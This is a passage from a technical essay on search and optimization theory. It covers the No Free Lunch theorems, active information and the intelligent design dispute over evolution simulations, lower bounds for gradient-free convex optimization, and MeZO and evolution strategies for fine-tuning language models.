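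*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) also uses Kolmogorov complexity to formalise the preference for simple explanations. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that this work assumes a distribution over problems that favours short programs, then finds that some algorithms do better under it. That finding is consistent with the theorems. The reply seems correct, but it is weaker against Goldblum and colleagues, who measured real datasets. Using their result still requires assuming that future datasets will resemble past ones.

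Wolpert never meant the uniform average as a description of the world. It is a tool for separating an algorithm from the problems it meets. The chance that algorithm a achieves a performance of φ after m evaluations is

P(φ | m, a) = Σ P(f) × P(φ | f, m, a),

summed over all objectives. P(f), the probability of meeting objective f, has nothing to do with the algorithm. The algorithm does well if it suits the objectives that are likely to come up.

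For example, give 001, 010 and 100 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Trying C, then B, then A finds the 1 in 1.7 evaluations on average, while the opposite order takes 2.3. If the probabilities of 001 and 100 change places, so do the two averages. It is therefore not enough to know that some objectives are likelier than others. The searcher has to know which ones, and use an algorithm that reflects this. (Conservation-of-information theorems try to account for that knowledge in bits.)

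Wolpert applies the same reasoning to cross-validation, a common way of choosing between learning methods by testing them on data held back from training. Averaged over all problems, choosing the method that does worst on those tests works as well as choosing the one that does best. No scientist would choose the worst, and Wolpert concludes that scientists share an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to state formally.

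### Stating a ranking and spotting a missing class

Anyone who claims that one method beats another should therefore start by naming a class of problems, such as objectives that count matches with a hidden string of 100 digits. They should then show that the class is not closed under shuffling, by finding one member that falls outside the class when its scores are shuffled. In this guessing game, they can swap the scores of the best and worst strings. A string that scores 0 then differs by one digit from strings that score 99, which never happens with an objective in the class.

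The ranking has to come from a proof or an experiment, and it holds only within that class. In the guessing game, flipping each digit in turn is more than ten times as fast as the standard evolutionary algorithm. The ranking reverses if the digits come in 50 pairs and a pair earns a point only when both digits match. This class is not closed either, since one flip changes the score by at most 1 out of 50. A searcher that flips each digit in turn and keeps only improvements can't fix a pair that starts with both digits wrong, and only about one random string in 1.8 million has no such pair. The evolutionary algorithm also accepts changes that leave the score the same, so it can fix one digit of a pair and then the other, and it finds the hidden string in roughly 2,000 evaluations. Convex objectives have their own rankings, which depend heavily on dimension.

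Writers who skip this step typically give a ratio between two methods without naming a class of problems, as in "Gradient descent is a billion times more efficient than evolution." Others conclude from a list of benchmarks that the winner is the better optimizer "in general", without saying what the benchmarks have in common. Wolpert and Macready warn against generalizing from a few sample problems in this way. In *No Free Lunch*, Strauss and Balasubramanian suspect that many papers would never appear if their authors had to explain how they got around the theorems.

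A quick check for any claim that one score-only method outperforms another is to imagine shuffling the scores at random among the candidates. The advantage would vanish on average, so a claim that doesn't exclude shuffled objectives is too broad. People make the opposite mistake when they cite the theorems to argue that comparing optimizers is pointless because all are equally good. That argument holds only for a class of problems that is closed under permutation and in which shuffled versions of the same objective are equally likely.

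## Crediting the search or its setup: active information

When a method suits its problem, some of the credit may belong to the setup, such as the encoding of the candidates, the starting point or the objective. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, and Robert Marks, an electrical engineer, proposed measuring that contribution in bits. They have used the measure to argue for intelligent design, the view that living things bear signs of an intelligent designer, but its definitions don't depend on that view.

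Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, compare two chances of success. Blind search succeeds with probability p, and the search under study, which they call the assisted search, succeeds with probability q. Then

endogenous information = log₂(1/p),

exogenous information = log₂(1/q),

active information = log₂(1/p) − log₂(1/q) = log₂(q/p).

Endogenous information measures how hard the problem is for blind search. Exogenous information measures how hard it remains for the assisted search, and active information is the difference between the two. If the assisted search always succeeds, its active information equals the bits of optimization in its result, measured against blind search.

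Their first example is a combination lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. Eight different tries have an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening it, so the endogenous information is 13.6 bits. Someone told that every digit is even has only 3,125 combinations to choose from. Eight tries then have an 8 in 3,125 chance, which leaves 8.6 bits, so the hint provides 5 bits of active information. If the hint is false, all eight tries fail, and the active information is minus infinity.

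### The weasel phrase

The best-known example is a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins that evolves the phrase METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. It copies a random string, with errors, and keeps whichever copy is closest to the phrase. The phrase has 28 characters, each with 27 possible values (26 letters and a space), so blind search finds it with a probability of 1 in 27²⁸, or about 1 in 10⁴⁰. This makes the endogenous information 28 × log₂ 27 = 133.1 bits.

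Dembski and Marks analyse a simpler search that keeps each character as soon as it is right and draws the others again at random. After Q tries, its chance of having the whole phrase is

q = (1 − (26/27)^Q)²⁸.

For 100 tries this is 0.52, which leaves 0.9 bits of exogenous information and gives 132.2 bits of active information. But 6.6 of those bits come from making 100 tries instead of one. Blind search also gains from extra tries, because Q tries multiply its small chance of success by about Q, which adds log₂ Q bits. Compared with 100 blind tries, the active information is 125.6 bits.

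In *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else*, Felsenstein (2009) gets a similar figure of about 124 bits by comparing the about 10⁴⁰ tries that blind search needs with the about 728 that one version of Dawkins's program needs.

Almost all of this help comes from the scoring. In the simpler search, the score shows which characters are right, so a searcher can try a string of 28 As, then 28 Bs, and so on, and work out any phrase within 26 tries. The information about the phrase is already in the scoring rule, and the search has to extract it. *New Peer-Reviewed ID Paper* (Dembski, 2010) reproduces an abstract that describes efficient extraction as the programmer's job.

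### Why a good search can cost as much as it saves

If a search's success depends so much on its setup, it also matters how hard a good setup is to find. Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, treat finding a setup as a second search, whose candidates are themselves searches. Their example is a grid of 16 squares, one of which is the target. Blind search has a 1 in 16 chance of picking the target, so the endogenous information is 4 bits.

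They represent each search by its probabilities of ending on each square, which add up to 1. If every way of dividing the probability among the squares is equally likely, no square has an advantage, so the target's average share is 1/16.

Now suppose that a fraction r of all searches find the target at least half the time. Those searches alone contribute at least r/2 to the average, so r/2 can't exceed 1/16, and r can't exceed 1/8. Picking one of them blindly therefore takes at least 3 bits of information. A search that succeeds half the time also saves log₂(8) = 3 bits compared with blind search on the grid. In general, r is at most p/q, so finding such a search takes at least log₂(q/p) bits, which equals the active information it supplies.

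The information actually needed to find such a search is usually much greater. With one target among K squares, the fraction of searches whose chance of success is at least q is (1 − q)^(K−1). For the grid this is 1 in 32,768, so finding a search that saves 3 bits takes 15 bits. While q is small, each further bit of active information roughly doubles the number of bits needed to find the search.

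All of this assumes a uniform measure over searches, meaning that every division of the probability is equally likely. Dembski and Marks justify it with Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities when nothing is known. But a real process may produce some searches far more often than others. If nine in ten of the searches it produces find the target at least half the time, picking one of those takes 0.15 bits and still saves 3 bits.

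Dembski and Marks also prove that if all targets are equally likely, average active information is never positive. Any apparent loss comes from averaging logarithms, so it is misleading to conclude, as they do, that a search based on arbitrary assumptions does worse than blind search. Suppose a search gives eight of the squares a probability of 3/32 each and the other eight 1/32 each. Its active information is 0.58 bits for the first eight and −1 bit for the rest, an average of −0.21, but its average chance of success is still 1/16, the same as for blind search.

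### Later versions of the theorems

George Montañez's *The Famine of Forte* (2016) gives the bound in a more general setting that includes machine learning. At most a fraction 2^(−b) of possible strategies supply b or more bits of active information, so at most about one in a thousand supplies 10 or more. A similar bound limits the fraction of problems that suit a fixed algorithm. An improvement of b bits is equivalent to blind search in a space 2^b times smaller.

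*The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019) extends this work to a fixed target and varying sources of information. Its main result is that an algorithm without bias does no better on average than uniform random sampling. "Bias" here means a tendency to favour some outcomes over others, such as a shopper's habit of rejecting underripe and overripe bananas.

Others have taken the measure beyond search. *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning* (2022) applies it to fine-tuning, which in cosmology is the claim that some constants of nature must fall within particular intervals. Chen and Díaz-Pachón (2025), in *Conserved active information*, address a gap in the original measure, which counts what a search gains on its target but ignores what it loses elsewhere. In the simplest case, where every outcome is either in the target or outside it, their replacement is

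conserved active information = log₂ [p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))].

Suppose p is 1%. Raising the chance of success, q, to 50% gives 5.6 bits of active information but −4.7 bits of conserved active information. Chen and Díaz-Pachón interpret a negative figure as a redistribution of information already in the system. Raising q to 99.9% gives +3.3 bits of conserved active information, which they interpret as information from outside. But lowering q to 0.1% also gives +3.3 bits, because the formula gives the same value for q and 1 − q. Conserved active information therefore has to be used together with active information to distinguish near-certain success from near-certain failure.

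### The dispute over ev and Avida

Dembski, Marks and their colleagues used active information to examine two well-known simulations of evolution. The first, ev, models the evolution of binding sites, which are short stretches of DNA where other molecules attach. Picking out 16 sites in a simulated genome of 256 bases takes log₂(256/16) = 4 bits per site. Selection favours genomes with working sites and no extra ones. The site sequences begin with no information and evolve to hold about 4 bits each. If selection stops, that information decays.

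In 2010, Dembski, Marks and two colleagues argued that ev is little evidence that Darwinian search can generate new information. In their view, ev reuses existing information with the help of a well-designed search, a biased structure and tuned settings. Ev's creator replied that they had considered only the information needed to locate the sites and had ignored the information that builds up in the genome. On this account, selection transfers information from the environment into the genome, and ev shows how. The calculation fits real bacteria quite well, since locating the sites where *E. coli* begins making its proteins should take about 10.2 bits per site, and the measured sequences hold about 10.35.

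Marks then agreed that the genome gains its information by extracting it from the environment, which leaves little disagreement about what ev does. The remaining questions are whether moving information into a genome counts as creating it, and whether the environment's information needs a designer.

In Avida, the second simulation, small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. In a 2003 study, Richard Lenski and colleagues gave programs extra processing time for performing logical operations. Programs evolved to perform complicated operations by way of simpler ones, and some of the solutions surprised the researchers. They concluded that random mutation and natural selection can produce complex functions. Winston Ewert, Dembski and Marks argued that such searches succeed by using problem-specific information, often inefficiently.

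Rewards for simpler operations are certainly part of the setup. Dembski and Marks call the general approach stair-step search, and their own example shows that finding the steps also takes information. Finding a certain 36-character phrase blindly is a 171-bit problem. Finding two shorter phrases first, and using the letter frequencies of each to guide the next search, reduces the total to 142 bits. Leaving out the middle phrase reduces it further, to 121 bits, because finding that phrase takes more bits than it saves.

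Meester, a mathematician, rejects intelligent design but doubted Lenski's conclusion in *Simulation of biological evolution and the NFL theorems* (2009). Meester argued that a simulation can reach a very special target only if the programmer tailors the algorithm to the fitness function. In Meester's view, such a simulation relies on foresight, so it can't show how complexity arises without foresight. Meester added that surprising solutions don't change this, since even a toy program that always finds the word YES takes an unpredictable route.

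But the toy program supports this argument less than it seems to. Its points double from letter to letter, as in one version of the guessing game, so the score shows which letters are right. The same procedure would find any of the 17,576 three-letter words if the scores changed to match. The procedure therefore contains no information about YES, and all 14.1 bits that single out the word are in the scoring. Lenski's team did choose what to reward, and their result can't explain where rewards come from in nature. But it can still show that mutation and selection can build complicated functions when simpler ones are rewarded.

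### The argument against unguided evolution

In his larger argument, Dembski treats evolution as a search whose targets are extremely rare. He reasons that blind search would almost certainly fail to find them, so evolution must have had active information. If that information came from an earlier process, then on his account that process needed information too. Marks concludes that this regress points to an intelligent designer as the ultimate source. Panda's Thumb's *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015) quotes Dembski as saying that "Darwinian processes at best shuffle around existing information".

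Dembski develops the argument further in *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, saying that scientists looking for a natural law of increasing order have found the right problem but are pursuing the wrong kind of solution. The ID the Future podcast episode *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026) applies the same principle to the origins of life's features. Jeavons argues more cautiously, from computer science, that experience with evolutionary algorithms supports the claim that evolution generally needs considerable fine-tuning.

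Häggström's *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005) replies to an earlier form of Dembski's argument that was based on the no-free-lunch theorems. If every possible assignment of fitness to genomes is equally likely, the fitnesses of any two genomes are independent, even if the genomes differ by only one DNA letter. One mutation would then be as harmful as replacing the whole genome with a random sequence. Häggström points out that, given the human mutation rate, we would all be dead. In reality, similar genomes usually have similar fitness, and most single-letter mutations in humans have no detectable effect.

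Dembski replied that an orderly fitness surface must itself be the work of a designer. Häggström sees no reason to expect nature to produce a uniformly random surface, since similar causes often have similar effects. Assuming such a surface also makes it impossible to learn from evidence that the surface is orderly, because past scores then carry no information about future ones. Even if biologists tested 1,000 pairs of neighbouring genomes and found nearly equal fitness within each pair, they would have no reason under this assumption to expect the next pair to match.

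Joe Felsenstein and Tom English object to the uniform measure over searches. They accept the theorems, but point out that the average includes searches that ignore fitness and searches that prefer lower fitness. A population of reproducing organisms whose genes affect their survival can't behave like most of those searches. Felsenstein and English showed in a simple model that such a population finds higher fitness far more effectively than random guessing, even without assuming a smooth fitness landscape.

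Physics then makes the fitness surface smoother, because most things interact weakly. When Felsenstein moves a pebble in the yard, the trees and fences stay where they are. Many genes likewise have little effect on each other, so a small genetic change usually has a small effect on fitness.

Ewert replied that this only moves the problem, because a process biased towards producing birds is at least as improbable as birds. He also argued that natural selection needs a suitable fitness surface, which Darwinism doesn't explain. The first argument again assumes the uniform measure, which is the point in dispute. The second is fair, but the laws of physics may be enough to supply such a surface. Felsenstein accepts that people can still ask where those laws came from. Even if a designer made them, natural selection would still be the process that produces organisms.

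The objections refute the claim that the theorems rule out unguided evolution. They don't show that evolution can reach a given adaptation in the time available, since even a smooth fitness surface can have peaks that selection can't reach.

### Recording what the setup supplied

Dembski and Marks ask researchers to state both the difficulty of the problem and the amount of active information in the search, which is the useful part of their work for someone comparing optimizers. The active information can also be broken down by source. Suppose a program finds the weasel phrase after its user has removed the 15 symbols that the phrase doesn't contain and supplied the first 10 characters. Removing the symbols reduces the difficulty from 133.1 bits to 28 × log₂ 12 = 100.4 bits. Supplying the characters leaves 18 to find, which reduces it to 64.5 bits.

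| Source of help | Bits, counting encoding first | Bits, counting starting point first |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller alphabet (encoding) | 32.8 | 21.1 |
| First 10 characters (starting point) | 35.8 | 47.5 |
| Scores, as used by the search | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| Total | 133.1 | 133.1 |

The two kinds of help overlap, so the share credited to each depends on which is counted first. Any published breakdown should state the order of counting. The last 64.5 bits are due to the objective and the search together.

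Active information can come from an optimizer's encoding and starting point as well as from its use of the scores, but a common mistake is to credit the optimizer with the whole total. Running blind search with the same encoding and starting point separates the two contributions. Suppose an optimizer succeeds in 80% of its runs. With the same number of evaluations, blind search succeeds once in a billion runs in the original space, but in 20% of runs from the optimizer's setup. Of the optimizer's 29.6 bits of active information, the encoding and starting point supplied 27.6, and its use of the scores added only 2. The same test applies when the starting point is an already trained network.

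In most real problems nobody can count the good candidates, so p and the total are unknown. The 2 bits in this example don't depend on p, because they are the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of two success rates, log₂(80/20), and both rates can be measured by running the two searches from the same setup.

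## Estimating the cost of lacking a gradient as dimension grows

How much more effort a search needs with only scores than with gradients often depends on the dimension, d. On a tilted plane in d dimensions, only one direction leads straight down, and the d − 1 directions at right angles to it are flat. A search that takes one step along each of these directions takes d steps, only one of which goes downhill. Wentworth's estimate that only about 1/d of the effort is useful is based on this reasoning.

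A small enough step in a random direction goes downhill half the time, however many dimensions there are. But in high dimensions nearly all directions are almost level, because the slope along a random direction in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d of the steepest slope. A searcher limited by how far it travels, like the swimming bacterium, therefore has to go only about √d times as far as it would by following the gradient.

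On a curved surface, a searcher can't make up for a shallower slope by taking longer steps, as it could on a plane if only the number of trials counted. In a round bowl, for example, a step of length t along a direction with downhill slope s changes the loss by −st + t²/2. The best step has length s and lowers the loss by s²/2. If s is 1/√d of the steepest slope, the best step lowers the loss by only 1/d as much as the best step in the steepest direction. In 1,000 dimensions, one step of the ideal length in the steepest direction reaches the bottom, while steps in random directions need about 693 tries to halve the loss, even at their ideal lengths.

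Using the scores more cleverly helps only a little on this bowl. If the bowl's curvature is known, one gradient is enough to get close to the bottom. *Near-Optimal Exact-Value Zeroth-Order Complexity for Smooth Strongly Convex Optimization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with the same knowledge, the best deterministic method using only exact scores needs between d − 1 and d + 1 of them.

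### Known rates with and without gradients

The table shows how many gradients or scores a method needs to get within ε of the lowest possible loss on a convex objective, leaving out constant factors. A *Lipschitz* objective has a limit on its slope, and a *smooth* one has a limit on its curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. A *strongly convex* objective has at least some minimum upward curvature in every direction. The condition number, κ, is the limit on curvature divided by that minimum. Accelerated methods add a form of momentum.

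| Objective | Gradients needed | Scores needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | 1/ε² | d/ε² |
| Smooth | 1/ε | d/ε |
| Smooth, accelerated method | 1/√ε | d/√ε |
| Smooth and strongly convex | κ log(1/ε) | dκ log(1/ε) |
| Smooth and strongly convex, accelerated method | √κ log(1/ε) | d√κ log(1/ε) |
| Lipschitz, two noisy scores per sample | 1/ε² | d/ε² |
| Lipschitz, one noisy score per sample | 1/ε² | at least d²/ε² |

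The score-only rates for smooth objectives come from Nesterov's *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (2011), which he later published with Vladimir Spokoiny. Each step of his method uses two nearby scores to estimate the slope along one random direction, then moves along that direction in proportion to the slope. For Lipschitz objectives, Nesterov proved only that this method takes at most about d² times as many steps as a gradient method. Shamir's *An Optimal Algorithm for Bandit and Zero-Order Convex Optimization with Two-Point Feedback* (2015) reduced the factor to d with another simple two-score method.

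The last two rows come from *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013), where each score depends on a randomly drawn sample of data. A second score helps so much because scoring two candidates on the same sample cancels much of the noise.

Duchi and colleagues describe the penalty for lacking gradients as a factor of √d, while Nesterov describes it as a factor of d. They differ mostly because Duchi and colleagues compare errors after the same number of steps, while Nesterov compares the steps needed to reach the same error. On a Lipschitz objective, the error after k steps is about 1/√k with gradients and √(d/k) with pairs of scores. If d is 10,000, using scores gives 100 times the error after the same number of steps, and takes 10,000 times as many steps to reach the same error. For smooth objectives the errors are 1/k and d/k, so the factor is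 d by either measure. Acceleration changes them to 1/k² and d²/k², so the factor is d² in error but still d in steps.

Using more scores per step does not avoid the penalty. With m random directions per step, the error factor falls to about √(1 + d/m). Using d directions therefore gives roughly the same progress per step as a gradient, but each step requires about d scores.

### A lower bound for exact scores

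Until 2026, theorists had proved this factor of d necessary for Lipschitz objectives only when the scores are noisy. The counting argument sets no limit for exact scores, so a method using them might have needed no more scores than a gradient method needs gradients. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ruled this out, up to logarithmic factors, in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*.

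Their theorem covers convex objectives with slopes of at most 2 on a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The method may use randomness, unlimited computation and all earlier scores to choose each query. To get within ε of the minimum with a probability of at least one half, whatever the objective, it needs at least

c × d × min(d, 1/ε²) / log(min(d, 1/ε²))

queries, where c is a constant, d is large enough and ε is small enough.

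For errors larger than 1/√d, this bound is about d/ε², which Shamir's method matches apart from a logarithmic factor. For smaller errors it is about d², however small ε becomes, and a method Protasov published in 1996 comes close to it. The nearly quadratic bound for deterministic methods in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* is also d²/log d, at an error of about 1/√d, where gradient methods need only about d queries.

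The proof uses objectives made from k random vectors, a₁ to aₖ, each about 1 unit long:

f(x) = the largest of a₁·x, a₂·x, …, aₖ·x.

The lowest value of f in the ball is usually around −1/√k. Since the largest of k numbers is at least their average, f(x) is at least s·x/k, where s is the sum of the vectors. If f(x) is near this minimum, x must therefore point substantially away from s, so the searcher has to learn the direction of s.

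Each score reveals little about that direction because it gives only one vector's component along the queried direction, whereas a gradient would give the whole vector. Zhang and colleagues show that even if the searcher also learns which vector produced each score, the squared length of its best estimate of s grows by at most about (log k)/d per query on average. The squared length of s is about k, so a useful estimate takes about dk/log k queries. Setting k to a suitable fraction of min(d, 1/ε²) gives the theorem. Every deterministic method usually fails on these random objectives, so randomized methods do too.

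For d = 10⁹ and ε = 0.1, 1/ε² is 100, so a gradient method needs on the order of 100 gradients. The lower bound on the number of scores is on the order of 10⁹ × 100/4.6, or about 2 × 10¹⁰, and Shamir's method needs around 10¹¹. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so these figures are only rough.

Smoothness does not remove the factor of d either. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Near-Optimal Deterministic Exact-Value Complexity for Smooth Convex Optimization* that deterministic methods need about d/√ε scores at moderate accuracy, the same as the accelerated rate in the table. Wu and colleagues also found that strongly convex objectives require about d√κ scores over a limited range of condition numbers. An AI system did nearly all the research for both papers.

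### When few directions matter

These bounds describe the worst case, and some problems in a billion dimensions are very easy. Suppose the loss is (a·x − 1)², where a is an unknown direction. A searcher starting at x = 0 can pick a random line through that point and measure the loss at three points on it. The loss along the line is a parabola, so three measurements determine it, and the searcher can jump straight to its lowest point, where the loss is zero. The jump is typically tens of thousands of times as long as the shortest route, but nearly all of the extra distance is in directions that don't affect the loss.

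The hard objectives in the 2026 proof also depend on few directions, at most 100 when ε is 0.1. But there the searcher has to stay inside a ball of radius 1, so it can't make such long jumps.

Most objectives curve by different amounts in different directions. The *effective rank*, r, is the sum of the curvatures divided by the largest one. More exactly, it is the trace of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) divided by its largest eigenvalue. A round bowl in d dimensions has r = d. If ten directions have a curvature of 1 and the rest are flat, r is 10. *DPZERO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the curvatures fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With a billion parameters, every direction has some curvature, but r is only about 21.

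The effective rank affects how large a step the searcher can safely take. A random step goes mostly sideways, which does harm only where the loss curves upward. Suppose a method measures the slope along a random vector z and moves the parameters by −η × slope × z, where each component of z follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. On a convex quadratic objective with gradient g and largest curvature ℓ, the average change in the loss is at most

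−η|g|² + ½η²(r + 2)ℓ|g|².

For an ordinary gradient step, the factor r + 2 becomes 1. The score-only method therefore needs steps about r + 2 times smaller, and about r + 2 times as many of them. This agrees with Whitelam's result for a simple genetic algorithm.

Yue, Yang and colleagues (2023) proved a bound of this kind for Nesterov's method on quadratic objectives in *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency*, with the sum of the curvatures replacing d times the largest curvature. In linear regression, scaling every data point to a fixed length keeps this sum below a constant, so the bound no longer grows with the number of parameters d.

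For more general smooth convex objectives, the dependence on d weakens but does not disappear. Yue and colleagues give a bound with one term that grows as ε^(−1/2) and depends on the curvatures, and another that is d × ε^(−2/7). At ε = 10⁻⁶, the second term is about 52d, compared with 1,000d in the older bound.

A small effective rank also doesn't help if another part of the method scales with d. Private training, for instance, adds noise to hide whether a particular example was in the training data. Zhang, Li and colleagues analysed a simple score-only version that adds noise in all d directions, and its error bound grew in proportion to d even when r was small. Adding noise only to the measured slope, which is a single number, removed nearly all of this dependence.

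### Fine-tuning language models without gradients

In 2023, language models provided a large practical test. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, introduced MeZO, a memory-efficient zeroth-order optimizer. At each step it draws a random vector z with one component per weight, and measures the loss on the same batch of examples at w + δz and w − δz, where δ is a small number. It then computes

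slope = (loss at w + δz − loss at w − δz) / 2δ

and subtracts η × slope × z from the weights. An evolution strategy builds its steps from similar perturbations.

MeZO was designed mainly to save memory. Backpropagation has to store intermediate values and gradients, and the Adam optimizer also keeps a running history of past gradients. MeZO avoids this, and it doesn't store z either, because it can regenerate the same random numbers from a seed. On a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, it could fine-tune a model with 30 billion parameters, while Adam could fine-tune one with only 2.7 billion. For a model with 66 billion parameters, all the changes to the weights can be reconstructed from the seed and 20,000 measured slopes, which together take up less than 0.1 megabytes.

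MeZO has been much faster in practice than classical theory suggested. With one random vector per step, the average squared length of its gradient estimate is d times that of the true gradient, where d is the number of parameters, so without further assumptions its steps must be d times smaller. Malladi and colleagues used it to fine-tune RoBERTa-large, which has 350 million parameters, in 100,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for Adam. For OPT-13B, which has 13 billion, they used 20,000 steps, compared with 625. MeZO therefore took 100 times as many steps on the smaller model and 32 times as many on the larger one. These were preset training budgets, so the ratios measure the slowdown only roughly.

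On seven of 11 tasks with OPT-13B, the best version of MeZO performed within 1% of Adam or better, but on CB, a test of whether one statement follows from another, it scored 69.6 and Adam scored 83.9. Each MeZO step took much less compute, and fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model took half as many GPU-hours as with Adam, though that figure depends heavily on the implementation. MeZO can also train directly on accuracy, which has no useful gradient, but on one topic-classification task this gave 68.6% accuracy, compared with 94.3% using the usual loss.

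Malladi and colleagues explained the speed with a theorem about effective rank. If the curvature near the current weights has an effective rank of at most r, MeZO's guaranteed progress per step is smaller than gradient descent's by a factor that is proportional to r and does not depend on d. Averaging n random vectors per step reduces the factor to about r/n. Under stronger conditions, including that the gradient stays large wherever the loss is well above its minimum, MeZO needs about r/n + 1 times as many steps in total as gradient descent.

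The evidence that r is small was indirect, because measuring it in a large model would have taken too much computation. Malladi and colleagues cited earlier findings that trained networks have only a few strongly curved directions and that fine-tuning can work within a subspace of fewer than 200 dimensions, though the size of such a subspace is not the same as the effective rank. Their own experiments gave some support. Tuning far fewer parameters should have made MeZO much faster if its speed depended on d, but it did not.

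Pretraining also explains much of MeZO's success. MeZO worked only with a prompt that made the new task resemble the text prediction the model had already learned. The search therefore started close to a good solution.

*FZOO* (2025) similarly reports that methods like MeZO need tens of times more steps than gradient-based methods. It introduces a faster method that adjusts its step size according to how much the losses vary. This method needed a third as many forward passes as MeZO on average, and an eighteenth as many on RoBERTa-large, where it converged about as fast as Adam.

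Lacking a gradient can lower accuracy as well as increase the number of steps. *AdaMeZO* (2026) compared gradient-based training with MeZO on RoBERTa-large, using 16 training examples per class. Gradient-based training averaged 73.0% accuracy over six tasks, and MeZO averaged 64.8%. The gap was 1.2 points on one sentiment task and 17.7 on topic classification.

### Mistaking the worst case for a prediction

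It is a mistake to estimate how long training would take without gradients by multiplying the time it takes with them by the raw parameter count. For RoBERTa-large, which has 350 million parameters, this rule would turn Adam's 1,000 steps into 350 billion. MeZO used 100,000, so the prediction is too high by a factor of 3.5 million. A ratio that equals the number of parameters, with no measurement to support it, is a sign of this error.

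The lower bounds prove only that some objectives with d parameters are that hard. Predicting how many times more work a particular problem takes without a gradient requires either an estimate of its effective rank or a trial in which a gradient method and a gradient-free method start from the same point and run until they reach the same loss. Repeating the trial with models of different sizes shows whether the ratio grows with d.

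The opposite mistake is to apply a ratio of 32 or 100 to training from random weights. This training does not start near a good solution, and its effective rank may be much larger.

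## Reading mutation and selection as a gradient estimate

A search that uses only scores can follow the gradient on average. Evolution strategies (ES) do this by averaging random perturbations, and several proofs extend this to mutation and selection.

Let θ be the central list of parameters and f(θ) its score. ES scores copies at θ + σε, where ε contains one random number per parameter, from a bell curve with a variance of 1, and σ sets the size of the noise. If E stands for the average over all possible perturbations, the average score of the copies is

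J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)].

With a single parameter, a copy lands at x = θ + σε with a probability density p(x) proportional to exp(−(x − θ)²/2σ²). Moving θ changes how often copies land at each x, but not the score there, so only p(x) has to be differentiated. Its slope with respect to θ is p(x) × (x − θ)/σ², which is p(x) × ε/σ. The slope of the average score is therefore the average of the score times ε/σ. The same holds for every parameter, so

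∇J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε) × ε] / σ.

The right-hand side contains only scores and random numbers that the program generated itself. ES estimates it by averaging over N copies.

For example, if f(x) = x², θ = 3 and σ = 0.1, one copy gives the estimate 90ε + 6ε² + 0.1ε³. The odd powers of ε average to zero and ε² averages to 1, so the estimates average to 6, the correct slope. But the first term makes a single estimate wrong by about 90. That term comes from the score of 9 at the starting point, which all the copies share.

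With paired perturbations, the program scores both θ + σε and θ − σε and uses half the difference, which cancels the part common to both scores. The estimate becomes 6ε², which is typically wrong by about 8.5. Subtracting the group's average score from each copy's score has a similar effect.

Many programs also replace scores with ranks. *EA4LLM* (2025) gives the weight of each copy as 2 × rank/(N − 1) − 1, with ranks running from 0 to N − 1. Five copies that score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1,000 get weights of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so one extreme score can't dominate the update. *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods* (2019) describes a version that gives every copy in the bottom half the same weight. The drawback of using ranks is that the update no longer estimates the gradient of the average score. Another common choice is to divide the scores by their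 standard deviation, which also makes the step size largely independent of how steep the slope is.

### How noise changes the objective

The gradient in the formula is the gradient of J, a smoothed version of f. Smoothing helps when f has no useful slope. Suppose a candidate passes a test only if its one parameter exceeds some mark, and θ is one σ below the mark. The slope of f at θ is zero, but 15.9% of the copies pass. If θ moves a tenth of a σ closer, 18.4% pass, so J has a slope there. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives 2/σ² as a limit on the curvature of J, which holds even for pass-or-fail scores like this one.

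Smoothing can also change which candidate is best. Take two bell-shaped peaks, one with height 10 and width 0.1, the other with height 5 and width 2. With σ = 1, copies centred on the narrow peak score 1.0 on average and copies centred on the broad peak score 4.5, so the broad peak is the better candidate under ES even though it is lower.

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) showed this effect on two-dimensional surfaces in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. One surface was a hill with a small hole at the top where the score is zero. With σ = 0.16, ES settled in the middle of the hole because most of its copies landed on the high ground around it. With σ = 0.002, it stayed on the hole's edge, as ordinary gradient following does. On another surface, large noise let ES cross a flat gap with a score of zero to reach higher ground. When there was nothing on the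 far side, ES stayed where it was. Gradient following with enough momentum also crossed the gap, but it ran off the edge even when there was nothing beyond. Large noise was a handicap on a ridge that narrowed as it rose, because too many copies fell off the sides.

Lehman and colleagues then trained networks with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk, using ES, TRPO (a gradient-based reinforcement learning method) or a genetic algorithm. They took ten networks that walked about equally well from each method and made 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of each network. The ES networks kept significantly more of their performance than the others. They were more robust than the genetic algorithm's networks even when the latter's perturbations were only about a ninth as large. The ES objective rewards this robustness, because ES trained with noise of the size used in the test. The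 result is good evidence that ES with large noise does more than follow the local slope, but it doesn't show that ES solutions are better for someone who needs only one unperturbed network.

### How closely the estimate follows the gradient

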